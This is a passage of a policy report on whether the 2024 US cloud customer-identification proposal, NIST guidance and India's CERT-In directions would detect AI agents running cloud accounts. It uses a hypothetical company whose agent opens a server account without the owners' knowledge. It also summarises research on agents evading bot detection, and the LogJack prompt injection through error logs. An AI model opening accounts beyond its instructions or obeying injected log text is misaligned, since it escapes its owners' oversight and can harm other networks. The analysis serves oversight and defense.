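| UK company, three American owners | Three US persons | Yes, because the company is foreign |
| Delaware company, three UK owners | Three foreign individuals | Yes |
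| Delaware company, three American owners | Three US persons | No |
| Delaware company, five UK owners with 20 percent each, and an American manager who alone has substantial control | One US person, the manager | No |

If Marram were a Delaware company with American owners, the provider's duties would end once it had established those facts. It would not have to collect the rest of the proposal's minimum data or keep the records for two years, even if the agent had the same instructions, budget and servers as in the British version. The exemption would also cover an account opened by an agent, since the Bureau of Industry and Security described it as covering accounts opened "by or on behalf of a U.S. person".

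The last row is more troubling. Five people in the United Kingdom own the whole company, yet it falls outside the rules because no single owner reaches 25 percent and an American runs it. The owners' joint power to dismiss the manager probably doesn't count as substantial control, because none of them could do so alone and the definition refers to an individual. Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips goes further up the chain of ownership, covering any customer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

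The bureau intended an account's exit from the rules to be reversible. The provider would have to verify the customer if a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or if the customer resold it to a foreign person. This is difficult to enforce as drafted, because the customer's duty to report new owners is part of the provider's identification program, which no longer covers an account that has left the rules. An American could sell the company that holds the account to a foreign buyer a week after sign-up and might not have to tell the provider. A sale often brings new staff, whose logins might attract attention, but an AI agent can keep running the servers exactly as before.

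Providers also objected that they could not tell who qualified for the exemption without checking everyone. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, argued that a provider would have to verify every potential customer and all its beneficial owners to be sure it complied. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include IBM and Oracle, expected that providers would have to look for ownership information on customers of any size, including publicly traded companies. Both groups wanted lighter duties, so they had reason to emphasize the burden.

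The rule text gives them some support, however. One paragraph requires the provider to "determine" whether the customer and its owners are US persons, using reasonable due diligence. Another ends the provider's duties if it "verifies" their US status through the same procedures that apply to foreign customers. The bureau describes a milder requirement in its explanation, under which providers would collect data from everyone but would not have to verify Americans.

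How easily an agent could use the exemption for American customers would depend on how strictly providers checked who qualified. As the i2Coalition pointed out, the proposal does not specify what information is enough to show that a customer is American, or whether a provider may rely on the customer's own answer. If the customer's answer is enough, an agent can type it as easily as a person can. Otherwise, the provider needs ownership documents, which companies usually keep private. Delaware does not require the owners' names when someone forms a company there, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its register.

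### Companies that no individual controls

Suppose now that Marram is a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) with 30 owners, none holding more than 5 percent. Its operating agreement, the contract that sets out how an LLC is run, leaves all business decisions to the agent, and the owners can change the agreement only by unanimous vote. No individual meets the 25 percent ownership threshold, and arguably none has substantial control, so Marram may have no beneficial owners. The proposal does not specify what a provider should do in that case, and its wording allows two answers.

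On one reading, the company has no beneficial owners, so it meets the requirement that all of them be US persons. The Delaware company is itself a US person, so it would be exempt even if all 30 owners live abroad. A British company with the same structure would not be exempt, because it is a foreign customer. The provider would still have to verify the British company's details, including its business name, its address and the country whose law governs it, but would record no beneficial owners. This reading therefore benefits companies formed in the United States most, and an agent's user can choose to form one there.

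The other reading treats the blank space as a failed check. Under the proposal, the provider's procedures must let it form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity. If it cannot verify an entity in the usual ways, or doubts what it has learned, it must seek more information about the individuals involved, including those who signed for the account. If it still cannot establish who the customer is, its procedures may allow limited use or closer monitoring while it keeps trying, but they must specify when it should decline to open an account and when it should close one if its attempts fail.

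The wording slightly favors the first reading. The provider must know the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners, and if it has good evidence that there are no beneficial owners, it has not failed to identify anyone. The purpose of the rule favors the second, because investigators need a person to contact. In practice, the provider would often lack good evidence, since a company with no beneficial owners looks the same on a form as one that is hiding them. The i2Coalition warned that possible penalties of up to $250,000 per violation would push providers toward caution. Most would probably insist on a human name, and the 30-owner company could easily give the name of an owner who might know nothing about the servers.

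Other rules on company ownership have had the same difficulty. While the Treasury was writing the rule for its ownership register, the FACT Coalition (2022), which campaigns for openness about who owns companies, asked it to clarify what "substantial control" means for newer kinds of organization. One example was the decentralized autonomous organization, whose members typically make decisions by voting through software on a blockchain.

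### Companies without human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law might allow a company with no owners. One person would form an LLC, adopt an operating agreement that binds it to follow a software system's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. If the company survived the withdrawal, the software would in effect control a legal entity that could own property and make contracts. Under the 2024 proposal, the company would be an entity and could be a customer. If it was formed in the United States, it would also be a US person.

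Whether the company would survive depends on state law. Many states follow a uniform act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that the founder could override this rule in the operating agreement, because it is not among the rules that the act bars an agreement from changing. In Delaware, by contrast, an LLC with no members dissolves unless, within 90 days or another period that the agreement sets, the last member's representative agrees to continue it and to bring in a new member. Corporations are a less promising vehicle because Delaware requires every director to be a natural person.

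Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI regulation, rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes and doubted that courts would accept it. The Delaware provision supports his doubt, because it appears to give a company time to find a new member, which is hard to reconcile with a company designed never to have one. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor writing in 2018, thought existing law allowed algorithms to control companies. This alarmed him because criminals could use such companies and there would be no human controller to punish. No court appears to have decided the question.

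A founder could try to avoid the dispute by using two LLCs, each the only member of the other, with the same software running both. State law allows one company to be a member of another, so each LLC would have a member. A provider that asked who owned either company would be given the name of the other, and no individual would own 25 percent of either. A court might well refuse to recognize the arrangement, but a provider opening an account in a few minutes would have no ruling to rely on.

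Even in these companies, somebody may have control in practice. Someone has to pay for the machines the software runs on, and a person who holds the administrator's password or can rewrite the agent's instructions arguably exercises substantial control. The founder may keep these powers after withdrawing as a member. This would not appear in the company's papers, so the provider would have to learn it from the founder or from the account's activity.

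If the founder opened the cloud account before withdrawing, the provider would have a real person's name on file as the sole owner. The proposal requires customers to report new beneficial owners but does not mention owners who leave. The provider might discover the change at its next periodic check if the company were foreign, but the rules would already have stopped applying to the account of an American company with an American founder.

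## What would the identity check at sign-up record about an agent?

The identity check in the 2024 proposal would record fairly full details of the company behind an account but almost nothing about an AI agent that runs it. The minimum list covers names, addresses, payment, contact details and internet addresses. It does not identify who is filling in the form or who will give the account its instructions, so an employee and an AI agent signing up for the same company would give mostly the same answers. The place of use and the internet addresses could differ, because an agent may work from a different machine than the staff.

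### The list filled in for Marram

Section 7.302(d)(1) of the proposed rule, in AGORA's copy, lists what a provider must obtain before opening an account for a foreign customer. Marram's July account is a good test because the agent opened it without any owner knowing. The provider would need every item below instead of a name, two email addresses and a payment token.

| Required information | What the provider would record for the July account | Would an employee's sign-up look different? |
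|---|---|---|
| Name | Marram Bookings Ltd and any other names it trades under | No |
| Address | Its main place of business, the country whose law governs it and the names of its three owners | No |
| Place of use | The location or locations from which Marram will use the servers | Possibly, if the agent runs in a data center and the staff work in an office |
| Means and source of payment | The company card, or the token that stands for it | No |
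| Email address | A second company address | Only if the employee used a personal work address |
| Telephone | The company's number | No |
| Internet addresses, with dates and times | The machine that sent the request, then every later access | Possibly, for the same reason as the place of use |

The proposal would require the same list for each foreign beneficial owner. The July account would therefore need entries for the company and three people, and Marram's agent would have to supply addresses and telephone numbers for two owners who have never dealt with the provider. If the agent didn't have those details, it would have to ask for them, and the owners would learn of the account before it opened rather than when their accountant queried the bill. But the provider would already have collected everything for the March account, and nothing in the paragraphs on collection and verification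 stops it from reusing those details. If it did, nobody would contact the owners in July.

The place of use is the item most likely to reveal an agent, though only by accident. The proposal does not define the phrase, which could mean the office where Marram's staff work, the server rented from another company where its agent might run, or the developer's data center where the agent's AI model runs. An owner filling in the form would write the office address, and so would an agent copying from company records. A provider could not conclude much even from a data center's address, because companies have long managed their servers with ordinary scripts that run on other servers.

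The payment item can be a card number, an account number, a customer or transaction identifier, a cryptocurrency wallet address or the equivalent for any other payment method, so the token that Stripe sends for Marram's purchases would probably qualify. An investigator would then have to ask Stripe for the card behind it. A wallet address alone would not be enough to open an account, because even a seller that accepted digital payments from anyone would need the buyer's name, address and telephone number.

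The proposal asks for an email address but does not require it to belong to a particular person. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether providers should have to verify every prospective customer's email address or payment method. Providers usually verify an email address by sending a code or link, which anyone who can read the mailbox can use. Marram's agent can read the company's mail, so it would pass this check without deceiving anyone.

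The provider must obtain the full list of identifying information before opening the account, but the internet address item includes the date and time of each access or administrative action, and at sign-up there has been at most one. The provider would have to collect the rest while the account is running. Under the rule text, the purpose of this record is to keep verifying that the foreign person still owns or controls the account. The record of an agent that works steadily from the same server would tend to confirm that, though the provider might learn other things by monitoring it.

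The bureau left out national identification numbers because, after reading the public's comments, it concluded that checking them would be unduly burdensome and was not necessary to verify identity. A passport or tax number would have tied each owner's entry more firmly to one person, but it would not have helped recognize the agent, since Marram's owners are real people who do own the company.

### Whether Americans would fill in the list

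In the bureau's explanation, providers collect the minimum data from every customer, but the rule text requires it only from "any potential foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner". For everyone else, providers must specify in their procedures what information they will request to decide whether the customer is American.

If Commerce had adopted the draft unchanged, the text would normally have prevailed over the bureau's account of it, because an agency's explanation can help interpret a regulation but can't add duties to it. The difference matters most for exempt customers, such as a Delaware version of Marram with American owners. Under the bureau's account, the provider would still have the customer's telephone number, payment details and internet addresses on file. Under the text, it might have only what it needed to decide that the customer was American. An investigator who traced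 an attack to an account run by an agent would have much more information in the first case.

Providers might have to delete even that information. The bureau asked whether it should require providers to securely delete data for accounts that only US persons opened, own and can access. Commerce was surely thinking of human and corporate users. Read literally, the wording would exclude an account that an agent can access, because an agent is not a person, but a provider would be unlikely to keep the data for that reason.

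### How a provider would verify Marram

After collecting a customer's details, the provider must verify them well enough to meet the "reasonable belief" standard. Each provider would write its own procedures to suit its services and customers, so an agent that opens accounts with several providers could face a different check at each one. The bureau estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure counts the main American providers, and the higher one adds every American telecommunications reseller, though the bureau did not expect the rule to affect most of the resellers.

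A provider could verify customers through documents, other methods, or both. If it uses documents, it must specify which ones it accepts and how it makes sure they are valid. It must also describe any other methods it uses, but the proposal does not list examples. Banks, which have a similar choice under their own rule, contact the customer, compare the details with public databases or credit agencies, or ask for references from other banks.

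The choice of method would largely determine whether anyone at Marram heard about the July account. If the provider asked for documents, the agent could upload copies of Marram's genuine certificate of incorporation and its owners' genuine passports, as long as the company keeps them in its files. A search of the UK's public company register would also succeed, and nobody at Marram would know about it. If the provider instead rang the company and reached the largest owner, she would confirm that Marram exists and that she owns 40 percent of it, and she might add that she had never heard of a second account. The proposal would let each provider choose the register over the call, and the register is cheaper.

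The provider might even find a discrepancy between Marram's form and the UK register of people with significant control. The register generally lists individuals with more than 25 percent of a company, while the proposal counts those with at least 25 percent. Marram's third owner, who has exactly 25 percent, would be on the form but probably not on the register. The proposal requires the provider to record how it resolved any substantive discrepancy, and a note about the two thresholds would be enough here.

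Marram would then have passed every step, and the provider's belief about its identity would be reasonable and correct. The file would identify a real company and its three real owners, and include valid documents and details of a working card. The provider would have to keep it for at least two years after the account closed in September. An investigator could use it to reach someone able to answer for the servers, but could not learn from it that an agent rented them or that none of the owners knew at the time.

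The proposal's further check on the individuals behind an account, such as those who signed for it, would not apply, because ordinary verification succeeds and raises no doubt about Marram's identity. If it did apply, it would probably lead to the largest owner, who accepted the provider's terms before the agent opened either account. The corresponding paragraph in the bank rule refers to individuals with authority or control over the account, which would suit a search for the operator slightly better. But it too covers only individuals and applies only after ordinary verification fails.

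The provider's procedures for failed verification must also cover honest customers who fail the check and people whose details someone else used to open a fraudulent account. Marram could be an honest customer who fails, for instance if the agent had no copy of one owner's passport and nobody answered its request for one.

Allowing limited use of an account during verification is riskier when an agent operates it. The rule text calls for verification before an account opens but allows this exception, and the bureau asked whether providers should be able to grant any access before verification. A person might take a day to learn how to use the service, but an agent can rent servers and finish a job within minutes. Closing the account a week later may therefore achieve little unless the provider limited what the agent could do in the meantime.

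Each year, the provider would tell Commerce how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer and how it had resolved each case. That count would not include Marram's two accounts or any others that agents opened for genuine companies.

AI also makes identity evidence easier to forge, which weakens these checks whether a person or an agent operates the account. This problem differs from Marram's, where all the evidence is genuine.

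### What the federal identity guidelines cover

The bureau asked whether the rule should refer providers to Special Publication 800-63, the digital identity guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. NIST has since replaced the edition current at the time with a fourth revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published in July 2025. A provider following the series today would use that revision.

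The guidelines are written for human subjects. In its explanation of the main roles, NIST's *Digital Identity Model* states that "a subject is a person". NIST defines a digital identity as one or more attributes that uniquely describe a subject in a given context, so under these definitions an AI agent has no digital identity of its own. A company doesn't seem to have one either, so the guidelines could help a provider verify Marram's three owners but would not explain how to verify Marram itself.

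The process begins with identity proofing, which establishes that an applicant is who they claim to be. The service asks for evidence and personal details, identifies the individual they refer to, and checks that the information is authentic and accurate. It then enrolls the applicant as a subscriber and registers one or more authenticators to the new account. An authenticator is something the subscriber uses to log in, such as a password or a device that holds a secret key. At each later login, the service checks that whoever is logging in possesses and controls one of these authenticators.

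Marram's owner could go through all of this and then let the agent use her login. The service would be right that the login was hers and would have no reason to notice that software was using it. NIST makes subscribers responsible for keeping control of their authenticators and guarding them against theft. Knowingly giving an agent access isn't theft, but it is debatable whether the owner has kept control.

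Biometric checks come closest to requiring a person. NIST describes a fingerprint or face scan as a way to verify someone who is physically present at authentication, and allows it only together with a physical authenticator. If a provider required a scan every time a customer opened an account, the July account could not have opened until one of the owners took part. This would also prevent Marram's owners from using their agent as intended, because they gave it standing instructions to avoid having to approve each step. If the provider required a scan only at enrollment, an owner would complete it once and the agent could then open accounts without them.

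The guidelines mention an "agent operating on their behalf" in a passage about digital wallets, which are programs or hosted accounts that hold a person's credentials. The agent there is a part of the wallet arrangement that presents those credentials to a website, not an AI system that makes decisions.

NIST officials know about the gap. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST suggested that non-human identities may be the next great challenge and that software agents acting for people will need a new set of controls. He gave multifactor authentication as an example. A password and a device give a service some evidence about a person, but passing the same test means something very different when a machine does it. Citing the 2025 guidelines in the cloud rule would therefore make providers surer of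 an account's human owner without giving them more information about who or what operates it.

### India's list asks for the purpose

India already has a list of customer information for cloud companies, and two of its items could be relevant to an agent. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's agency for cyber incidents, issued the list on 28 April 2022 in its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*. The directions cover data centers, cloud companies, providers of virtual servers, and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another machine.

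| | 2024 US proposal (rule text) | India's 2022 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whose details | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | All customers |
| Name, address and telephone | Required | Required, with "validated" details |
| Email | Required | The address used at registration |
| Internet addresses | Those used to access or administer the account, with times | The one used at registration, with the time, and those the customer receives or uses |
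| Payment details | Required | Not listed |
| Place of use | Required | Not listed |
| Dates of hire | Not listed | Required |
| Purpose of hire | Not listed | Required |
| Ownership | Individuals with substantial control or at least 25 percent | "Ownership pattern" |
| Minimum time for keeping records | Two years after closure or last access | Five years after the registration ends |

India's list requires providers to record the internet addresses they allot to a customer, so an investigator who knows which address an attack came from can find out who was renting it. The American list concentrates on the addresses from which someone controls the account. Those addresses are closer to the operator, but they identify a machine and not what is running on it.

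The purpose of hire is the more promising of the two extra items, but it usually wouldn't reveal an agent, because a customer's reason for wanting servers usually doesn't depend on who operates them. For the July account, an honest answer would be "extra capacity for holiday bookings". Only Marram's agent could have given that answer in July, because none of the owners knew the account existed, but a person opening the account would have given the same one. A customer could add that an agent will be in charge, but the directions don't require it.

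The stated purpose could still help if an agent exceeded its instructions. Suppose Marram's agent registered an account for reservation websites and then used it to mine cryptocurrency. The provider would have a written purpose that did not match the account's use, and might ask the company about it. This would depend on how specific the statement was. CERT-In described the item in four words and set no standard of detail, so "business use" may well be enough.

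"Ownership pattern" means less than a beneficial ownership test. In its FAQ on the directions, CERT-In (2022) explained that providers should keep basic information on the type of customer, such as an individual, a partnership or a company, "with brief particulars of key management". CERT-In set no ownership percentage and did not ask providers to trace shares to their ultimate owners. The FAQ is guidance without legal force, so a provider could not be certain that this information was enough.

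The lighter test might work better for a company with scattered owners. The Delaware version of Marram with 30 small owners might have no beneficial owner under the American proposal, but an Indian provider would still look for its managers. If an agent made every business decision, the company might have no manager to name either, and CERT-In did not discuss that case.

India's rule is also less exact about verification. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, an Indian law firm, pointed out that the directions do not explain how a provider should validate a customer's details. An annex lists identity documents, including passports, driving licenses and voter cards, but only for businesses that deal in virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, which have a separate duty. A cloud company has to devise its own check, much as it would under the American proposal, but without that proposal's "reasonable belief"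 standard to meet.

### How India has enforced its directions

The directions were due to take effect 60 days after CERT-In issued them. On 27 June 2022, the last of those days, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) postponed the duty to record validated names, addresses and contact numbers until 25 September, because providers had asked for time to build a way to validate them. Small and medium-sized businesses received the same extension for all of the directions. Larger providers still had to record the purpose and ownership items from the original date.

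At the time, a company that failed to comply risked a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, and the person responsible risked up to a year in prison. CERT-In promised to use this power reasonably and only where the failure was deliberate. It also said it would request customer data case by case after an incident, rather than collect it continuously. As in the American proposal, the provider would keep the information until an investigator needed it.

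SnTHostings, a VPN provider, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court in September 2022. According to MediaNama (2022), it argued that they violated the rights to privacy and to do business and went beyond CERT-In's powers. The challenge included the customer records requirement and a separate duty to keep system logs for 180 days. The government replied in December that only "unscrupulous elements" would hesitate to give basic identity information. Marram's agent is a difficult case for that argument because it would give the information without hesitation, and the provider would know no more about who was operating the account.

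Inc42's *SnTHostings Sues Indian Govt, Challenges Legality Of VPN Rules* reported that many VPN companies had already moved their servers out of India by then. It is unsettled whether the duty to keep customer records still applies to a provider that moves abroad. CERT-In's answers apply the directions to any entity "in the matter of cyber incidents", which clearly covers reporting an attack but less clearly covers keeping customer records.

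Visible enforcement came later and concerned VPNs. Tom's Guide's *Top VPN becomes the latest to be hit* described the removal of six VPN apps from Apple's and Google's Indian stores, at the government's request, as the first major enforcement of the country's VPN rules. However, the removals may not have been enforcing CERT-In's directions, which it issued under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. TechRadar's *VPNs are disappearing from India's app stores* reported that the notices about one of the apps, Hide.me, cited sections 79 and 66 instead.

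No action against a cloud or virtual-server company over its customer records appears to have been reported. So there is little evidence of what Indian customers write when a cloud company asks their purpose, or whether any investigator has found the answer useful.

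## Would an agent be noticed after the account is open, and who would be told?

An AI agent that took over a cloud account would probably go unnoticed under the 2024 proposal. The provider would have to log every access, learn of new owners and recheck the customer's details from time to time, but a company can hand its servers to an agent without changing its owners or details. Providers could look for agents voluntarily, but researchers have mostly tested detection on websites, where typing and scrolling give clues that a cloud account rarely offers. Each provider would send the Commerce Department a yearly report on its procedures and customer totals, but the report would not name ordinary customers.

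### What the provider must keep checking

Section 7.302(f) of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require a provider to make customers report new beneficial owners. The provider would also have to verify periodically that customers' information is still accurate. The proposal sets no interval for this check and asks only for "risk-based" procedures, so a provider could check a small company like Marram quite rarely. The provider would also have to keep recording the internet address, date and time of each access or administrative action.

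According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, providers would identify new beneficial owners in the same way as the person who opened the account. Section 7.302(f) mentions only owners who join. But on the form they would send to Commerce, providers would describe how they learn about "adding or removing beneficial owners", which suggests that Commerce also expected customers to report departures. This would matter if the founder of a foreign company withdrew and left software in control, because the agent might be the only one left to report the founder's departure.

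The bureau also asked whether a foreign person who returns to an account after more than two years of inactivity should have to supply identifying information again. An account run by an agent would rarely be inactive that long, because an agent that looks after a website may log in every few minutes for years.

### Marram hands over its servers

Suppose Marram came to rely on its agent gradually. Before March, its websites ran on an account that one of its two technicians had opened with another American provider. That provider had checked the company and its three owners as the proposal would require.

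In the first year, the technicians did everything themselves, logging in during office hours to install updates and adding servers before the school holidays. In the second year, Marram connected an agent that watched the websites and suggested repairs, and a technician approved each one. By the summer, the technicians let it install updates and restart servers without approval, and they read its summary on Fridays. That autumn, one technician left the company and the other moved to customer service. The agent now chose the servers, changed the access rules and spent the budget, and nobody read the summaries.

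| Duty | What the provider would see before the handover | What it would see afterwards | Would Marram or the provider have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of new beneficial owners | Three owners with 40, 35 and 25 percent | The same three owners | No |
| Periodic verification | Company name, address, card, email and telephone | The same, perhaps with a new contact address | No, beyond updating the address |
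| Access log | Logins from Marram's office, mostly by day | Logins at all hours, perhaps from a data center | No, beyond recording them |

Only the access log changes much. If the agent runs on an office computer under a technician's login, the log shows the same address and user as before, but at odd hours. AWS has the same difficulty with commands from a local terminal. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), the problem affects every later log when an agent uses a person's credentials. Giving the agent its own identity would solve this for Marram, but the proposal would not require it.

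*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system for investigating break-ins that searches AWS's activity log by user, source address or time. A separate tool then looks up the type of credential used and whether the session was temporary. An investigator could use these records to identify the credential, but the records don't include who or what decided to use it. If a technician's credential were used at four in the morning, it might look stolen.

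Under the proposal, the log is for confirming who owns or controls the account. Marram still does, so a provider that studied the log closely would have nothing to report.

In the version of Marram with five owners holding 20 percent each, a handover could make the list of beneficial owners out of date. This would happen if the provider had listed a manager because she exercised substantial control, and she left after giving her decisions to the agent. But section 7.302(f) does not require the customer to report her departure.

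Commerce's newer rule on remote access to advanced chips also focuses on ownership. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters should obtain records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including whether anyone tied to China, Macau or certain other places owns or controls its customers. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that suppliers may need to know how customers use the capacity. Asking about use comes closer to asking who operates the account, but a company training an AI model would give the same answer whether its staff or an agent ran the job.

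### Red flags and the deterrence program

Under Section 7.306, a provider could apply to the Secretary of Commerce for an exemption from the identity checks if it had an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, a written set of procedures to detect, prevent and mitigate malicious cyber activity. The Secretary would consult the heads of the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence agencies. An exempt provider would not need a customer identification program or the yearly certification that goes with it, but it would have to report updates to its deterrence program each year. The Secretary could revoke the exemption at any time.

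The program is built around red flags, which the proposal defines as patterns, practices or specific activities that indicate possible malicious cyber activity. Malicious cyber activity means unauthorized activity that seeks to compromise or impair computers, networks or the information on them. An agent that keeps holiday websites online does none of this, so its presence is not a red flag. An employee who used the same servers to break into other companies would produce red flags even if no AI were involved.

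The proposal gives providers three categories of red flag to consider:

- suspicious personal information or identity evidence
- suspicious or anomalous activity in an account
- warnings from customers, victims of identity theft, law enforcement or others

Anomalous activity could bring an agent to the provider's attention by accident. Marram's logins would suddenly spread across the night, and in July a new account would rent six servers at once. The provider could then monitor the account, contact the customer, change the passwords, suspend service or do nothing. If it sent an email, Marram's agent could truthfully reply that the company needs extra capacity for the school holidays. As at sign-up, a phone call would be more likely to reach a person.

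A provider could also choose to address agents in its program. Under the proposal, it would have to consider how customers open and access their accounts, so a provider that accepts sign-ups through a protocol like Cloudflare and Stripe's could watch those accounts more closely, though the proposal would not require it to.

An exempt provider would not have to collect the names of Marram's owners, so an investigator asking about the July account might find less on file. But a program that watches conduct could stop an agent that attacks other networks, which a sign-up check on the company behind it would not do. The bureau asked whether better event logs, kept to help detect and investigate incidents, should count as a best practice that earns an exemption. Detailed logs would help an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, even if nobody realized it was an agent.

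Red flags are less useful when an attacker takes control of an agent without logging in to the account. *LogJack* (2026) describes how this could happen to agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. An attacker triggers an error in a public website and includes text that the website copies into its error log. The agent reads the log and may treat the text as an instruction to run a command. *LogJack* assembles 42 such texts for testing agents. If one worked on Marram's agent, the login, internet address and card would all be the usual ones, even though the instructions came from an attacker. The provider might notice only when the agent started doing something harmful.

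### Telling agents from people on websites

In 2026, three research teams published tests of whether a website can recognize AI agents among its visitors. All three got good results, but under conditions that favored the detector.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites and visited them with six web agents and several ordinary automation tools. They also visited by hand as a human baseline. They then trained a program on 80 percent of the 1,370 visits to identify the kind of visitor, and tested it on the rest. The result depended on which data about each visit the program was given.

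| Evidence | Share of visits assigned correctly |
|---|---|
| Internet address and the network it belongs to | 59.6% |
| Opening message of the encrypted connection, which varies with the software | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Details of the browser, such as screen size and permissions | 93.1% |
| All of the above | 99.3% |

Agents that ran in their maker's data center were easy to identify from the network evidence. Agents on the user's own computer were much harder to identify because they shared its internet address and often its browser. The 99.3 percent figure should be treated with some caution because all the human visits came from the researchers' two laptops, and human visits to a website with thousands of real visitors would vary far more.

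Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" mode some agents offer to hide themselves often made them easier to spot, because it produced combinations of settings that real browsers don't have. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defense when they used one of the AI models in the test. The defenses included puzzles designed to keep software out, so a puzzle on a cloud provider's sign-up page might not stop an agent.

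*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) had a better human sample. It recruited 56 students, who used their own computers to book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site, and recorded 546 completed tasks. Seven agents did the same tasks, with 1,000 runs each. Behavior separated the agents well, since some pasted text instead of typing it and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. Browser details alone did not, because several agents shared the same browser. The researchers' detector recognized all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. However, students at one university are still a narrow group, and a developer could make an agent move the mouse more naturally.

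Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents 30 times each through a test site and compared them with people and with crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk). Their classifier identified every type of visitor correctly when it had the complete record of a visit. After only three requests, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was a little over 60 percent.

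Kang and colleagues also found that the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked nearly alike at the network level, but mouse and keyboard behavior distinguished Claude from Gemini. The order in which a visitor's software offers encryption methods divided the six agents into two groups. This division probably reflected the type of machine each agent ran on, so an agent moved to a different type of machine might change groups.

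### Why cloud accounts are a harder case

Most detection research sorts website visitors into humans and bots, according to *Known By Their Actions* (2026). That distinction is useful on a website, where software visitors are unusual enough to be interesting. A cloud provider that did the same would classify a large share of its customers as bots, because companies have automated most of the routine work of running servers. Scripts copy files every night, and other programs add servers when traffic rises or install new versions of applications. To recognize agents, the provider would have to tell them apart from these scripts and programs.

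It would also have to do this without the best evidence, because typing, scrolling and mouse movement can be observed only when someone uses the provider's website. Technicians usually manage servers through typed commands or programs that send requests directly, and the Cloudflare and Stripe protocol lets an agent get an account without visiting a page. The provider is left with the internet address and the opening message of the connection. Fayolle and colleagues reached 80.6 percent using those two together.

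Even that figure would probably be lower at a cloud company. A request from a data center is suspicious at an online shop but normal there, because cloud customers often manage one server from another. The opening message depends on the program that makes the connection, so it would be the same if Marram's technician and its agent both used the provider's own command-line program on the same computer.

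The order and timing of commands look more promising. A nightly script runs the same commands in the same order, while an agent may read an error and try something else. People do this too, but usually more slowly. Kang and colleagues found clear differences in pace between agents, though they warned that pace may change with the task or the website. None of the three teams tested its method on cloud account logs, so it is hard to know how well this would work.

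A customer can find its own agents more easily than the cloud provider can. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a detector for agents that employees run on company computers without permission. Its general rules count the use of command shells, the version-control program Git and the Python and Node.js programming tools as agent actions. Technicians use these every day, so their names alone would be weak evidence of an agent. But the detector runs on the computer itself, so it can also inspect which components a program has loaded, while a cloud provider receives only the requests that leave the computer.

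Some agents would be easy to find because their users have no reason to hide them. Agents that connect through AWS's server for AI tools, or that sign their requests, can be counted without guesswork. Finding the others would require a detector, which would have the least evidence about those accounts.

### How many flags would be right

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and agents run 1 percent of them. Its detector correctly classifies 95 percent of the accounts that agents run and 95 percent of the rest. These figures are illustrative, and 95 percent is generous given the evidence from websites.

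| | Agent-run | Not agent-run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |

The detector correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 accounts run by agents, or 95 percent. It also wrongly flags 49,500 of the other 990,000 accounts, or 5 percent. Only about 16 percent of the 59,000 flags are correct. Checking each flag for ten minutes would take employees about 9,800 hours.

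The share of flags that are correct depends on the detector's accuracy and the share of accounts that agents run. If agents run a share *p* of accounts, and a detector classifies agent and non-agent accounts correctly with the same probability *a*, the share of correct flags is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

| Share of accounts run by agents | Detector right on both kinds | Share of flags that are right |
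|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 16% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% |
| 20% | 95% | 83% |

As agents spread, a flag would therefore be more likely to be correct, even if the detector did not improve. It would also be less useful, because a provider learns little from finding an agent in an account if a fifth of its customers use one.

Running the detector again would not remove many of the false alarms, because a company with a lot of complicated automation would look like an agent each time. The 500 missed accounts would probably include many whose users had tried to hide the agent, and those may be the accounts that matter most to an investigator.

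Even if a provider correctly flagged an account as agent-run, the proposal would not require it to record the finding or tell anyone, because running an account through an agent is not malicious. The flag would be a useful warning only if agent-run accounts were more likely than others to be used for attacks.

### What Commerce would receive

Each year, providers would send Commerce a certification, mostly about their own procedures, rather than their customer files. It would describe how the provider verifies foreign customers and keeps their information accurate, and what tools it uses to detect malicious activity. It would also give the provider's total number of customers, describe its customer base in foreign countries, and list its foreign resellers.

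Accounts held by foreign customers whom the provider had not managed to verify would get more attention. The provider would have to state how many there were and give details of them, including:

- when it opened each account
- what it was doing to verify the customer, and by when
- anything else it knew about the nature of the account
- when it would close the account if verification kept failing
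- how it would stop the same customer from opening another one

The list does not ask for the customer's name. Marram would not be on it anyway, because the provider verified the company successfully.

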